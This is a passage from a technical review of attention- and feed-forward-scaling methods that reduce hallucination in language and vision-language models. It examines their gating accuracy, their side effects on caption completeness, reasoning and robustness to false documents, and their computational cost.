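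The best layer also differs between models. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which has 40 layers, it was layer 34. That is 85 per cent of the way through the network, compared with 56 per cent for layer 18 of 32, although Guo and colleagues describe the two as proportional. The proportional choice would be layer 22 or 23, and layer 22 scored 85.84, compared with 85.70 for the untreated model and 86.10 for layer 34. For mPLUG-Owl2 on MME, the best choice was layer 1, the first layer listed.

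On Qwen3-VL, by contrast, every strength from 0.3 to 0.8 gave nearly the same POPE score. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. But all of these scores were within 0.2 points of the untreated model's, so the intervention may just have had very little effect.

### How often the gate would be right

A gate limits the damage from a badly chosen strength by leaving most tokens unchanged, if it can identify the tokens that need correcting. AARF uses the token-based version of ReDeEP, which ranks hallucinated responses above truthful ones with an AUC (the share of hallucinated-truthful pairs ranked correctly) of 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth and 0.67 to 0.72 on Dolly (AC). A second version, which compares whole passages of the document and the response, did better in five of six comparisons and reached 0.84 for Llama 2 13B on Dolly (AC). However, it needs finished text, so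 it can't guide the choice of the next token.

These figures are for whole responses, so they don't show how many harmless tokens the gate flags at AARF's thresholds. The recall and F1 scores published with them don't show this either, because they seem to come from different thresholds. For example, the perplexity baseline ranked Llama 2 7B's RAGTruth responses no better than chance, yet its recall and F1 together would imply that 96 per cent of the responses it flagged contained a hallucination.

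An invented example shows why false alarms matter so much. Suppose a model generates 10,000 tokens, of which 500 (5 per cent) are hallucinated. The gate catches 70 per cent of these, or 350, and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the other 9,500, or 2,850. Only 11 per cent of the 3,200 flagged tokens are hallucinated.

A higher threshold helps, but it misses more hallucinations. The other rows of this table assume that the scores of hallucinated and harmless tokens follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.77, near the middle of the RAGTruth range.

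| Harmless tokens flagged | Hallucinated tokens caught | Total flagged | Hallucinated share of flagged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 3,200 | 11% |
| 10% | 41% | 1,154 | 18% |
| 5% | 28% | 613 | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 145 | 35% |

Even at the strictest of these thresholds, about two thirds of the flagged tokens didn't need any help.

A false alarm does no visible harm if the most probable token stays the same after the scaling. If the intervention repairs half of the hallucinated tokens it reaches, it makes 175 repairs in the first row, and does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 6 per cent of the 2,850 harmless tokens. In the third row, the break-even point is about 15 per cent. Stronger factors, such as 5 and 0.2, require a more selective gate.

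When the gate switches on within a hallucination also matters. In the ultrasound example from RAGTruth, the model has started the wrong range as soon as it writes "20". If the gate switches on only at the next number, the model may produce a range that appears nowhere in the document. A detector can therefore catch most hallucinated tokens and still miss the ones that determine the answer.

### Strength measured for each head

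AARF applies the same factor to every chosen head. In *AdaIAT*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much each head's attention drops when a vision-language model names an object that isn't in the image. Their method raises attention to the text the model has already generated. They argue that this text contains the relevant visual information, and that boosting image tokens directly tends to make captions repetitive.

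Zhong and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 7B describe 10,000 photographs, and its captions named 22,015 real objects and 9,473 absent ones. At each of these words, they recorded the average attention weight on each token generated so far. In most of the layers they examined, this weight was 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for real objects as for absent ones. The same ratio for image tokens was only between about 1 and 1.5.

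These averages determine both the timing and the strength:

1. Each layer from 5 to 18 gets a threshold halfway between its average for real objects and its average for absent ones.
2. If the layer's attention to the generated text is below the threshold at the current token, the intervention switches on in that layer.
3. Each head then multiplies its weights on the generated text by $1 + \alpha M^{l,h}$ and rescales all its weights so that they sum to one again.

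Here $M^{l,h}$ is the head's average for real objects divided by its average for absent ones, and $\alpha$ is an overall strength, set to 6 for this model. For a head that gives 10 per cent of its attention to the generated text, an $M$ of 2 makes the multiplier 13 and raises the share to 59 per cent. If $M$ is 1, meaning the head shows no deficit, the multiplier is still 7 and the share rises to 44 per cent. The adjustment for individual heads is therefore small compared with the increase applied to all of them. Multiplying by $M$ alone would restore the level seen with real objects.

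The measured gap may also come partly from position in the caption. Attention spreads over more tokens as a caption grows, so the average per token tends to fall. If captions tend to mention absent objects later, this accounts for some of the gap, and the gate will switch on more often towards the end whether or not the model is hallucinating.

The method made the intervention's strength easier to set. Zhong and colleagues compared it with a uniform, always-on version, using captions for 500 images. F1 combines the share of objects named in the caption that are really in the image with the share of the image's objects that the caption names.

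| Version | Strength $\alpha$ | Captions with an absent object | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | 49.0% | 77.9 |
| Uniform | 0.6 | 36.4% | 78.1 |
| Uniform | 0.8 | 29.8% | 76.8 |
| Uniform | 1.0 | 13.6% | 68.4 |
| AdaIAT | 4 | 34.6% | 78.9 |
| AdaIAT | 6 | 31.4% | 79.4 |
| AdaIAT | 8 | 29.4% | 79.2 |

Doubling AdaIAT's strength hardly affected F1, while raising the uniform version's strength from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered it by almost ten points. When Zhong and colleagues extended the uniform version to layers 5 to 31, only about 1 per cent of captions named an absent object, but F1 fell to 30.3, the share of distinct words fell from 0.60 to 0.04, and the captions were no longer usable. AdaIAT applied to the same layers kept an F1 of 78.4.

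The gate may contribute little to this. Moving the threshold from a tenth of the way between the two averages to the whole way changed the share of captions with an absent object by less than two percentage points, with no clear trend. A more likely reason is that the two versions intervene at different points. The uniform version changes the raw attention scores before the softmax, which is exponential. At a strength of 0.8, a raw score of 5 becomes 9, which multiplies the token's weight before normalization by about 55, whereas a score of 1 becomes 1.8, which multiplies it by only 2.2. AdaIAT changes the weights after the softmax, so every generated token gets the same multiplier within a head. Testing the gate, the measured ratios and the post-softmax change separately would show how much each contributes.

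### Acting only when the model is uncertain

Another way to choose the moment is to look at the model's confidence. Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, present CAI (Context-aware Attention Intervention), which raises attention to the image, but only in deep layers and only at uncertain tokens. At each layer from a chosen starting point, it applies the logit lens to the state from the layer before, and intervenes if the entropy of the resulting distribution $p$ is above a threshold $\gamma$:

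$$-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t > \gamma$$

In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "Yes" when asked whether a picture contained only one zipper. The starting layer was 26 and the entropy threshold was 0.2. Entropy was above the threshold at layers 26, 27, 29 and 30, so CAI raised attention to the image in the layer after each (27, 28, 30 and 31), and the answer changed to "No". Unlike AARF's gate, CAI's gate works during the forward pass.

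Lei and colleagues tried starting layers from 25 to 30 and entropy thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 on one part of POPE. Layer 27 with a threshold of 0.1 worked best. This threshold is so low that, if "yes" and "no" are the only options, the gate switches on whenever the model gives its preferred answer a probability below about 98 per cent.

CAI also tries to direct the attention to the right part of the image. It compares the current token's state at the bottom of the network with each image patch $i$, and uses the similarity to set the size of the boost to that patch's raw attention score $s_i$:

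$$s'_i = s_i + w_i\,|s_i|, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\cos(v_i,\,h)}}$$

In this formula, $v_i$ is the patch's vector and $h$ is the token's. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, $w_i$ always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A patch with no similarity to the token still gets 0.5, so the formula makes the boost more uniform than the description suggests. The paper's pseudocode omits the scaling that turns the product into a cosine, and this omission would allow larger differences between patches.

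On LLaVA-1.5, CAI's attention change alone reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object from 56.6 to 43.6 per cent and raised the POPE score from 74.8 to 77.1. PAI, an older method that boosts all image tokens equally, reached 54.8 per cent and 74.6 without its extra decoding step. These results favour selective intervention, but they don't isolate the effect of the gate, because Lei and colleagues tuned CAI's settings and ran PAI with its defaults. The full version of CAI also subtracts the predictions the model makes without the image, which lowered the caption rate further to 39.6 per cent and raised the POPE score to 83.7. This subtraction accounts for about a quarter of the total improvement on captions and most of the improvement on POPE.

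Lei and colleagues also prove that a small enough intervention lowers the loss at uncertain tokens, but they assume that the extra visual information already points towards the right answer. That assumption may not hold when a model hallucinates.

This gate misses confident hallucinations. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA named a plane that was not in the picture, and its entropy stayed below the threshold in most or all of the layers shown. Results for text models suggest that this could be a serious problem in retrieval-augmented generation. Perplexity, which measures uncertainty averaged over a response, distinguished faithful from unfaithful responses with an AUC of 0.68 for Llama 2 7B on Dolly (AC), but only 0.51, barely better than chance, on RAGTruth.

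## Side effects on completeness, knowledge and general ability

Attention heads and feed-forward layers also help a model write fluently, recall facts and reason, so changing them to reduce hallucination can damage these abilities. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether AARF causes such damage. The evidence comes from methods that either amplify attention or suppress feed-forward layers, but not both, and much of it concerns image captions.

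### Captions that say less

A model can hallucinate less simply by saying less. If each object named in a caption has an independent 10 per cent chance of being absent from the image, a caption with six objects has a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Naming only four objects lowers that chance to 34 per cent without making the model any better at recognising them.

Guo and colleagues report hallucination, recall and caption length for FADE and PAI, the older method that boosts attention to every image token. *Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) introduced PAI, which has two parts. The first raises the raw attention score $s$ of each image token to $s + \alpha|s|$ before the softmax. The second multiplies the model's normal prediction by 1.1 and subtracts 0.1 times the prediction it makes without the image. PAI's results therefore reflect the combined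 effect of both parts, not attention amplification alone.

The first two columns of figures in this table are percentages of captions and of named objects. Guo and colleagues don't give the unit of length, which is probably words or tokens.

| Model and method | Captions with an absent object | Named objects that are absent | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, untreated | 49.8 | 14.8 | 80.6 | 101.2 |
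| with PAI | 35.6 | 9.8 | 74.8 | 107.6 |
| with FADE | 46.6 | 14.1 | 78.7 | 98.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B, untreated | 57.8 | 17.1 | 78.6 | 105.6 |
| with PAI | 57.4 | 14.5 | 79.7 | 105.7 |
| with FADE | 55.0 | 16.6 | 76.3 | 105.4 |
| InstructBLIP 7B, untreated | 63.4 | 38.5 | 73.7 | 101.6 |
| with PAI | 48.6 | 37.9 | 58.1 | 68.8 |
| with FADE | 49.2 | 14.0 | 72.9 | 99.8 |

On LLaVA-1.5, PAI reduced the number of faulty captions by 71 out of 500, and FADE reduced it by 16. PAI's improvement did not come from shorter captions, since its captions were slightly longer and a smaller share of the objects they named were absent from the image. But both methods made the model overlook more of the objects that were there. If precision is the share of named objects that are present, F1 fell from about 82.8 for the untreated model to 81.8 with PAI and 82.1 with FADE, so by this measure the gain in accuracy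 did not make up for the loss of completeness.

PAI's result on InstructBLIP is much worse. The captions became a third shorter and recall fell by almost 16 points. The share of named objects that were not in the image barely changed, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the captions being shorter.

FADE seems to do far better on InstructBLIP, but the reported fall from 38.5 to 14.0 per cent in the second column is hard to believe. If captions name similar numbers of objects, the untreated model's figures imply that about 61 per cent of the objects in its faulty captions were absent. The same calculation gives 30 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and 28 per cent for InstructBLIP with FADE. The four other methods that Guo and colleagues ran on InstructBLIP also have rates near 40 per cent in that column. A difference in how they counted objects is more likely than a real fall of that size.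 The 14-point drop in faulty captions, with almost no loss of recall, is easier to accept and is FADE's best captioning result.

FADE's layer sweep on LLaVA-1.5 suggests that part of the effect of suppression is to change how readily the model names objects. Removing feed-forward layer 11 raised recall to 83.2 per cent but also raised the share of faulty captions to 58.0 per cent, while removing layer 20 lowered both. Across the twelve single-layer removals, the two measures had a correlation of 0.81.

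Adjusting the strength of the intervention at each token may avoid some of the loss. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector to the residual stream that pushes it towards states typical of tokens that depend heavily on the image. This method resembles AARF less than PAI and FADE do, since it adds something new instead of scaling what a component already produces. The study is still relevant because it compares a constant strength with one that varies by token, depending on how much the model's prediction changes when the image is removed.

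They tested both on AMBER, a benchmark that also measures coverage, the share of an image's listed contents that the description mentions.

| Model and steering | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, none | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| constant strength | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| varying strength | 19.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, none | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| constant strength | 20.0% | 48.9% |
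| varying strength | 16.7% | 51.2% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the image barely affects the probability of most tokens. Constant steering disturbs those tokens for no benefit. The two versions may also differ in average strength, so timing may not fully explain the difference. But the results suggest that a well-timed gate could reduce hallucination without making descriptions less complete.

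### More false "yes" answers

Extra attention to the image can increase hallucination on yes/no questions. On POPE's random questions about MSCOCO photographs, Guo and colleagues found that PAI left LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at 88.5 per cent but lowered InstructBLIP's from 87.2 to 69.0. On the adversarial questions about A-OKVQA images, PAI lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 74.6 to 55.7 per cent, not far above guessing.

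The accuracy and F1 scores show that, on the MSCOCO questions, InstructBLIP recognised about 84 per cent of the objects that were present, up from 77 per cent before the intervention. But it also wrongly confirmed about 46 per cent of the absent objects, up from 3 per cent.

Guo and colleagues proposed a rival method, and the settings they chose for PAI may explain the failure. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for LLaVA, which receives 576 image tokens, but to 0.2 for models that condense the image into a short sequence. InstructBLIP also condenses the image, to 32 tokens. Guo and colleagues list only one value of $\alpha$ for PAI, 0.5. If they used it for InstructBLIP too, it was two and a half times the value Liu and colleagues recommend for such models. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA, Shikra and MiniGPT-4, but have no InstructBLIP result for comparison.

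Results for a rival method can vary widely between papers. In Guo and colleagues' test, VISTA, another steering method, lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that were faulty from 49.8 to 19.2 per cent, and recall fell to 62.6. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it lowered the share only from 46.0 to 44.6 per cent, and recall was 77.0. The InstructBLIP result therefore supports the claim that a strength tuned for one architecture can fail badly on another more than it supports the claim that PAI could never work on InstructBLIP.

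A milder form of the same problem appears in newer models. *SAVAA* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports PAI's scores on POPE averaged over three image sources. The table gives the scores for questions about absent objects that are common in the image collection. The error rates in the last column are calculated from accuracy and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects recognised | Absent objects wrongly confirmed |
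|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 86.0 → 84.1% | 93.8 → 95.1% | 22 → 27% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 88.5 → 88.5% | 91.4 → 92.6% | 14 → 16% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 82.9 → 81.3% | 92.6 → 93.5% | 27 → 31% |

PAI made all three models more likely to say "yes". On the random questions, recall rose and precision fell in every model. *PAINT* (2025) suggests this happens partly because boosting irrelevant image tokens can amplify noise. A vague shape may then be enough for the model to confirm an object that isn't there.

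### Repetitive text

PAI can also make captions repetitive. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the model kept describing the same clock tower. According to them, extra attention to the image leaves less for the text already written, so the model repeats what it has already mentioned. Such repetition would explain why PAI's captions in the first table are longer than the untreated model's but cover fewer objects.

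Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on 400 images with detailed human captions. With PAI, the share of distinct words in LLaVA-1.5's captions fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between generated texts, rose from 0.06 to 0.24. Similarity to the human captions fell by 0.5 points on one version of BERTScore and 2.7 on another. HGAI, another method that boosts attention to the image, had almost the same results. These changes are too large to be explained by longer captions repeating more words, since caption lengths differed by only a few words.

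AdaIAT, which boosts attention to the generated text instead, kept the share of distinct words at 0.61 and raised Self-BLEU only to 0.07. Whether amplifying attention causes repetition evidently depends on which tokens lose attention when others gain it. In retrieval-augmented generation, boosting the attention weights on a document would also take attention away from the answer generated so far. AARF doesn't have this problem because it scales a head's whole output.

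PAI increased repetition less in newer models. The share of distinct words fell only from 0.62 to 0.61 in Janus-Pro 7B and from 0.65 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The share of faulty captions fell from 25.8 to 20.4 per cent in Janus-Pro, but only from 33.6 to 32.0 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL.

### Open-ended questions and general visual ability

MMHal-Bench tests a wider range of abilities than captioning does. Its 96 questions about images cover topics such as counting, comparison and spatial relations, and GPT-4 grades the answers for both hallucination and informativeness. In Guo and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 2.05 out of 4 without intervention, 1.83 with PAI and 2.09 with FADE. FADE's gain is about four points in total across the 96 answers, which could easily be chance.

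PAI lost 21 points across the same answers. Its score on the adversarial questions fell from 1.33 to 0.75, which is consistent with its false "yes" answers on POPE, although there are only 12 such questions. PAI made LLaVA's captions more accurate but its answers to questions worse, so a caption test alone would have overstated the method's benefit.

The methods do less damage on broader benchmarks. On the perception part of MME, where both models score near 1,500, PAI raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 3 points and lowered mPLUG-Owl2's by 16. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability, FADE raised InternVL3's score from 66.2 to 69.2 and barely changed the scores of two Qwen models. PAI raised InternVL3's score to 67.6 and lowered Qwen3-VL's from 86.5 to 85.7.

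However, FADE's MME result for LLaVA-1.5 comes from a setting that removes only 2 per cent of one layer's output, so it doesn't show how stronger suppression affects general ability. The appendix gives some evidence from MME's separate cognition part, which covers common sense, calculation, translation and reading code. LLaVA's score on this part fell from 363 with 1 per cent of layer 18's output removed to 328 with 30 per cent removed and 291 with 50 per cent removed, a total loss of about a fifth. FADE's setting for POPE removes 60 per cent of the same layer's output.

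The cognition scores also weaken FADE's headline result on MME. The setting with the highest perception score, a strength of 2 per cent in layer 17, had a cognition score of 348, tied for the lowest of the eight layers tested at that strength. Guo and colleagues report only perception in their main table and don't give the untreated model's cognition score, so the size of the loss is unclear.

### Arithmetic suffers most

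ParamMute removes far more than FADE and does correspondingly more damage. Huang and colleagues tested their trained Llama 3 8B with the eight chosen feed-forward layers at different strengths and compared it with a model given ordinary fine-tuning. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GPQA (very hard multiple-choice science questions) and CoQA (conversational questions).

| Version | GSM8K | GPQA | CoQA |
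|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 29.2 | 50.9 |
| ParamMute, layers off | 9.9 | 27.9 | 45.6 |
| ParamMute, layers at half strength | 54.4 | 28.8 | 52.3 |
| ParamMute, layers at full strength | 63.7 | 30.6 | 57.5 |

The model seems to have lost much of its ability to calculate or to reason through several steps. A GSM8K problem contains nearly all the facts needed to solve it, so a model that had lost only facts should still do well. Huang and colleagues treat the drop as a sign that ParamMute successfully suppresses parametric knowledge, although this explanation doesn't fit the pattern well. GPQA depends more on knowledge, but it could hardly show a loss because the comparison model scored only four points above guessing.

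Part of the fall in GSM8K accuracy comes from compounding errors. If every problem took five independent steps, a drop from 64 to 10 per cent overall would correspond to a smaller but still severe drop in the accuracy of each step, from 91 to 63 per cent.

The drop on CoQA may also reflect weaker reading ability. Huang and colleagues describe all three tasks as having no context, but in standard CoQA the prompt includes the passage that the conversation is about. If they used that form, ParamMute made the model worse at answering from a supplied text, which is the ability it is meant to improve.

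The damage was reversible. Restoring the suppressed layers at generation time, with no further training, brought the GSM8K score back to within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning. An operator could therefore suppress the layers for questions that come with documents and restore them for everything else. But this doesn't help when a single question requires both a document and calculation.

These results don't transfer directly to AARF, which changes only flagged tokens and never removes a layer completely. But AARF's factors for feed-forward layers, 0.5 and 0.2, are within the range where ParamMute lost between 10 and 54 points on GSM8K. Even a gate that rarely switched on could spoil a long calculation by causing a single wrong digit.

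### Losing facts that the document leaves out

Huang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of correct answers, which rises as the model gives them a lower probability. Without a document, the suppressed model had a higher perplexity than the untreated one, and the full ParamMute model had an extremely high perplexity. With a document, full ParamMute had a much lower perplexity.

Much of the increase without a document probably comes from training, because ParamMute's second loss can reward a model for getting worse at answering from memory. The test also doesn't directly measure how many correct facts became inaccessible, because it used questions that the original model had answered wrongly from memory.

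Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence from the small Gemma model they tested on capital cities. When the prompt contained no misleading text, removing almost any attention or feed-forward module lowered the probability of the true capital. Correct recall therefore depends on modules that compete with the context in other prompts.

Many practical questions require both the document and the model's stored knowledge. For example, a document might say that a company has moved its headquarters to Lyon, and a user might ask which country it is in now. The document gives the city, but the fact that Lyon is in France has to come from the model's stored knowledge. Strengthening only the information copied from the document could make the model answer "Lyon", and weakening the wrong feed-forward layer could make the country harder to retrieve. A test that rewards any answer found in the document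 might miss the first error.

ParamMute's tests with documents were not designed to detect this kind of loss, because the prompt always included a passage that was enough to answer the question. A model should decline to answer when it doesn't know the answer and its documents don't contain it, but neither context recall nor memory recall counts that as correct. The tests also don't show whether suppression makes a model more likely to copy something irrelevant instead of declining.

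### When the document is false

A method that makes a model follow the document it is given also makes it follow a false document. Li and colleagues show how vulnerable models are to false text without any intervention. They asked base models about capitals, athletes, authors, companies and languages in three conditions: with no misleading text, after one false sentence, and after a coherent passage supporting a false answer. They then used JuICE (Just Run Twice) to push the models towards answering from memory. The figures are the percentage of true answers, averaged over six datasets.

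| Model | No misleading text | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untreated | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, with JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, untreated | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, with JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE resembles AARF's attention half but can work in either direction:

1. It scales each head's output up or down on four examples, and keeps the few heads that help in every condition.
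2. It runs the model once and saves the outputs of those heads.
3. It runs the model again and adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads.

Using saved outputs reduces the risk that a change to one head alters what the next one contributes. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only questions about capitals, but the heads also worked for the other subjects. The true answers evidently remained available inside the models even when a false passage almost completely hid them.

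The same method can also push a model towards its context. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents contain a substituted answer, it raised agreement with the document from 38.7 to 58.4 per cent in Gemma and from 24.5 to 49.5 per cent in Llama 2 7B. The test counts agreement as success, although the extra matches are false statements. Scaling heads can therefore correct a model or mislead it, and someone has to choose the direction in advance, which in AARF is always towards the document.

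AARF could do little more harm when these models were given a fluent false passage, because they already repeated it almost every time. The risk is greater where a model would otherwise not repeat the false text. On ConFiQA, the benchmark of deliberately false documents, untreated Qwen 2.5 14B gave the document's answer 8 per cent of the time and its memorised answer 33 per cent of the time. After ParamMute, it gave the document's answer 72 per cent of the time and its memorised answer 9 per cent.

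Comparing the two benchmarks gives a rough idea of when ParamMute is worthwhile. For Llama 3 8B, it raised correct answers by 6.2 percentage points when the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. On ConFiQA, where the memorised answer is normally true, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 22.6 points. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the figures were 5.9 and 24.0. By this estimate, when document and memory conflict, one false document cancels the benefit of about four accurate ones, so ParamMute helps overall only if false documents cause less than about a fifth of these conflicts.

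False documents can reach that fifth even when they are rare, because they are much more common among conflicts than among documents in general. Suppose 2 per cent of documents are false and the model's memory is right 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, 98 will pair an accurate document with a wrong memory, and 18 will pair a false document with a correct one. False documents then cause 16 per cent of these 116 conflicts, and this share rises as the model's memory improves. These estimates combine benchmarks of different difficulty, and most of ParamMute's effect on ConFiQA comes from training, so the break-even point for suppression alone could be quite different.

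## Cost in time, memory and engineering

All of these methods take time, memory or engineering work, even those that need no retraining. Finding the right heads and layers, labelling data and tuning the settings happen once for each model, while the extra computation during generation recurs at every token. Most published timings cover only this extra computation, and for AARF, Sun and colleagues timed only the detector.

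### One-off costs

The time needed to find suitable heads varies widely. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) present PASTA in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. This method lets a user highlight part of a prompt and makes selected heads attend to that part more. To choose the heads, they steer one head at a time and test the model on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. For the 1,024 heads of LLaMA 7B, this takes about 4.1 million test runs. The search is needed only once per model, because the chosen heads also work on new tasks.

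*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEKA, which has the same purpose but changes the keys of the highlighted tokens instead of the attention weights. SEKA picks the heads whose keys change most when a relevant question replaces an irrelevant one. The selection takes one to two minutes, compared with about two hours for PASTA's search.

The longer search didn't always find better heads. Li and colleagues ran PASTA on Qwen3 4B with heads from both searches. On CounterFact, which tests whether a model accepts a new fact in its prompt, PASTA scored 97.2 with heads from the two-hour search and at best 83.6 with heads from the quick one. On a pronoun-changing task, it scored 47.2 with heads from the two-hour search and 95.8 with heads from the better version of the quick one.

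SEKA's one to two minutes don't include tuning its four settings. Li and colleagues chose these separately for each model and task, using 500 validation examples for two of the three tasks. In Qwen3 4B, the best value of the main strength setting ranged from 0.16 to 1.56, so a new task would probably need new tuning.

Finding the copying heads for AARF takes little compute because the score depends only on the model's weights. By a rough estimate, computing the full token-to-token matrix for every head in Llama 2 7B takes 170 trillion multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each), about as many as running the model on 25,000 tokens. A modern GPU can do this in a few minutes at most.

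Labelling takes more work, because AARF's choice of feed-forward layers depends on human judgements of the same model's responses. Sun and colleagues therefore had to add their own labels for Llama 3 8B. Anyone who wants to use AARF with a newer model would have to do the same, unless they trust an automatic judge.

Tuning also takes time. Suppose an engineer tests every combination of five factors for the heads, five for the feed-forward layers and four thresholds on 450 prompts. These 100 combinations would produce 45,000 answers, which a person or a program would then have to judge. Shi and colleagues measured 6.5 seconds per RAGTruth answer for the unmodified Llama 2 7B, so generating the answers one at a time at that speed would take 81 hours. Processing several prompts together would shorten this, but AARF's own overhead would lengthen it.

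### Measured costs during generation

Guo and colleagues timed several methods with LLaVA-1.5 7B on 500 POPE questions, using an H100 GPU. The table gives separate times for processing each prompt token and generating each new token.

| Method | Per prompt token | Per new token | Total per question | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.08 ms | 67.7 ms | 118 ms | 14.5 GB |
| FADE | 0.08 ms | 70.9 ms | 122 ms | 14.5 GB |
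| PAI | 0.11 ms | 111.7 ms | 184 ms | 14.5 GB |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 0.15 ms | 188.5 ms | 285 ms | 14.0 GB |
| VISTA | 0.34 ms | 239.3 ms | 459 ms | 14.5 GB |

The totals match a prompt of about 640 tokens, most of them from the image, followed by a single new token. A single token makes sense for yes/no questions, but the totals understate the overhead for longer answers. At the same speeds, a 100-token caption would take about 6.8 seconds with ordinary decoding, 7.1 with FADE, 11.2 with PAI and 18.9 with visual contrastive decoding. PAI's overhead would rise from 56 to 65 per cent, and visual contrastive decoding would take 2.8 times as long as ordinary decoding instead of 2.4.

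FADE only scales one vector of 4,096 numbers, which takes far less than 3 milliseconds on an H100. The difference therefore probably comes from the surrounding software or random variation. Memory use is unchanged because FADE stores nothing new.

Engineers can avoid this small overhead by scaling the weights before loading the model. Multiplying the layer's value vectors by 0.4 has the same effect as multiplying its output by 0.4 at every token, and the same method works for a head's output matrix $W_O$. Any always-on scaling of outputs can therefore run at normal speed in ordinary serving software. ParamMute could save time, because it switches off eight feed-forward layers completely. Skipping them in Llama 3 8B would avoid about 1.4 billion of the roughly 8 billion multiply-adds per token.

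PAI is slower mainly because it runs the model a second time at every new token to get a prediction without the image. The second run has a much shorter prompt, which would explain why the time per prompt token rises by less than half. Generation takes 65 per cent longer rather than twice as long, perhaps because the software processes both runs together.

Visual contrastive decoding also needs a second run, but with a distorted copy of the image, so both prompts are long and the time per prompt token nearly doubles. Two separate runs would account for about 135 of the 188 milliseconds per new token, and Guo and colleagues don't explain the rest. The method also used half a gigabyte less memory than ordinary decoding, though a second run should need more, so differences of that size in the memory column may not mean much.

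These percentages may not hold on an optimised server. Ordinary decoding took 68 milliseconds per token, but an H100 can read all of this model's weights in about 4 milliseconds, so most of that time was probably software overhead. On a faster system, the extra operation could take up a larger or smaller share of the time, depending on how well engineers integrate it.

### Why CoDA is slower

CoDA raises the attention weights of tokens that resemble the most-attended parts of the context. Shi and colleagues found that it increased the time per answer on RAGTruth by 15 to 17 per cent, from 6.50 to 7.54 seconds for Llama 2 7B, from 10.50 to 12.08 for Llama 2 13B and from 7.82 to 9.13 for Llama 3 8B. The researchers don't name the GPU they used.

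The extra time comes from two operations in each selected layer. CoDA averages the attention weights over all heads to find the most-attended tokens, then compares every token's value vector with theirs. CoDA chooses the layers in advance, so this adds no time during generation. Shi and colleagues say that the relative overhead stays stable with longer contexts because CoDA uses a fixed number of reference tokens. But in their equations, CoDA compares those tokens with every token in the context, so the work still grows with context length. The relative overhead can stay stable only because ordinary attention also slows down as the context grows.

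A second test, with prompts of different lengths, gave less consistent results.

| Prompt length | Without CoDA | With CoDA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 26.7 s | 33.5 s | 25% |
| 259 tokens | 28.3 s | 32.9 s | 16% |
| 341 tokens | 29.3 s | 37.4 s | 28% |
| 1,142 tokens | 33.5 s | 37.9 s | 13% |
| 2,600 tokens | 39.6 s | 44.7 s | 13% |

The added time ranged from 4.4 to 8.1 seconds, with no clear relation to prompt length. Random variation of a few seconds seems likely, so the range of 15 to 17 per cent is probably too precise for these measurements.

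### Estimating AARF's cost

Sun and colleagues argue that AARF is efficient because the detector accounts for most of its running time and is fast compared with other detectors. This comparison doesn't settle whether AARF is efficient, because a detector can process a finished response in one parallel pass, while AARF has to compute the scores again for each new token before it can continue. They also timed the detector only on Llama 2 7B and 13B, although it needs far more computation on Llama 3 8B. Elsewhere in the paper, they call token-level detection "computationally expensive" and recommend the version that compares whole passages, which AARF can't use.

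Most of the detector's arithmetic comes from the logit lens, which it applies twice for every monitored feed-forward layer. Each application multiplies a vector of width $d$ by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, $d$ is 4,096 and $V$ is 128,256, so one application takes about 525 million multiply-adds. Monitoring 30 layers requires 60 applications, or about 31.5 billion multiply-adds.

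AARF also seems to need a second pass through the model at every flagged token, because the gate can switch on only after a complete pass. Sun and colleagues don't describe this second pass, and AARF wouldn't need it if it only reweighted stored outputs instead of scaling components inside the running model.

Assuming a full second pass, the average cost of a token is roughly

$$C + 2\,|\mathcal{F}|\,d\,V + f\,C$$

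Here $C$ is the number of multiply-adds in an ordinary pass, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of monitored feed-forward layers, and $f$ is the share of tokens that the gate flags. The table uses the RAGTruth settings and an assumed $f$ of 30 per cent. All figures are arithmetic estimates in billions of multiply-adds per token.

| Model | Ordinary pass | Logit lens | Second passes | Total relative to an ordinary pass |
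|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (10 layers) | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 times |
| Llama 2 13B (17 layers) | 13.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 times |
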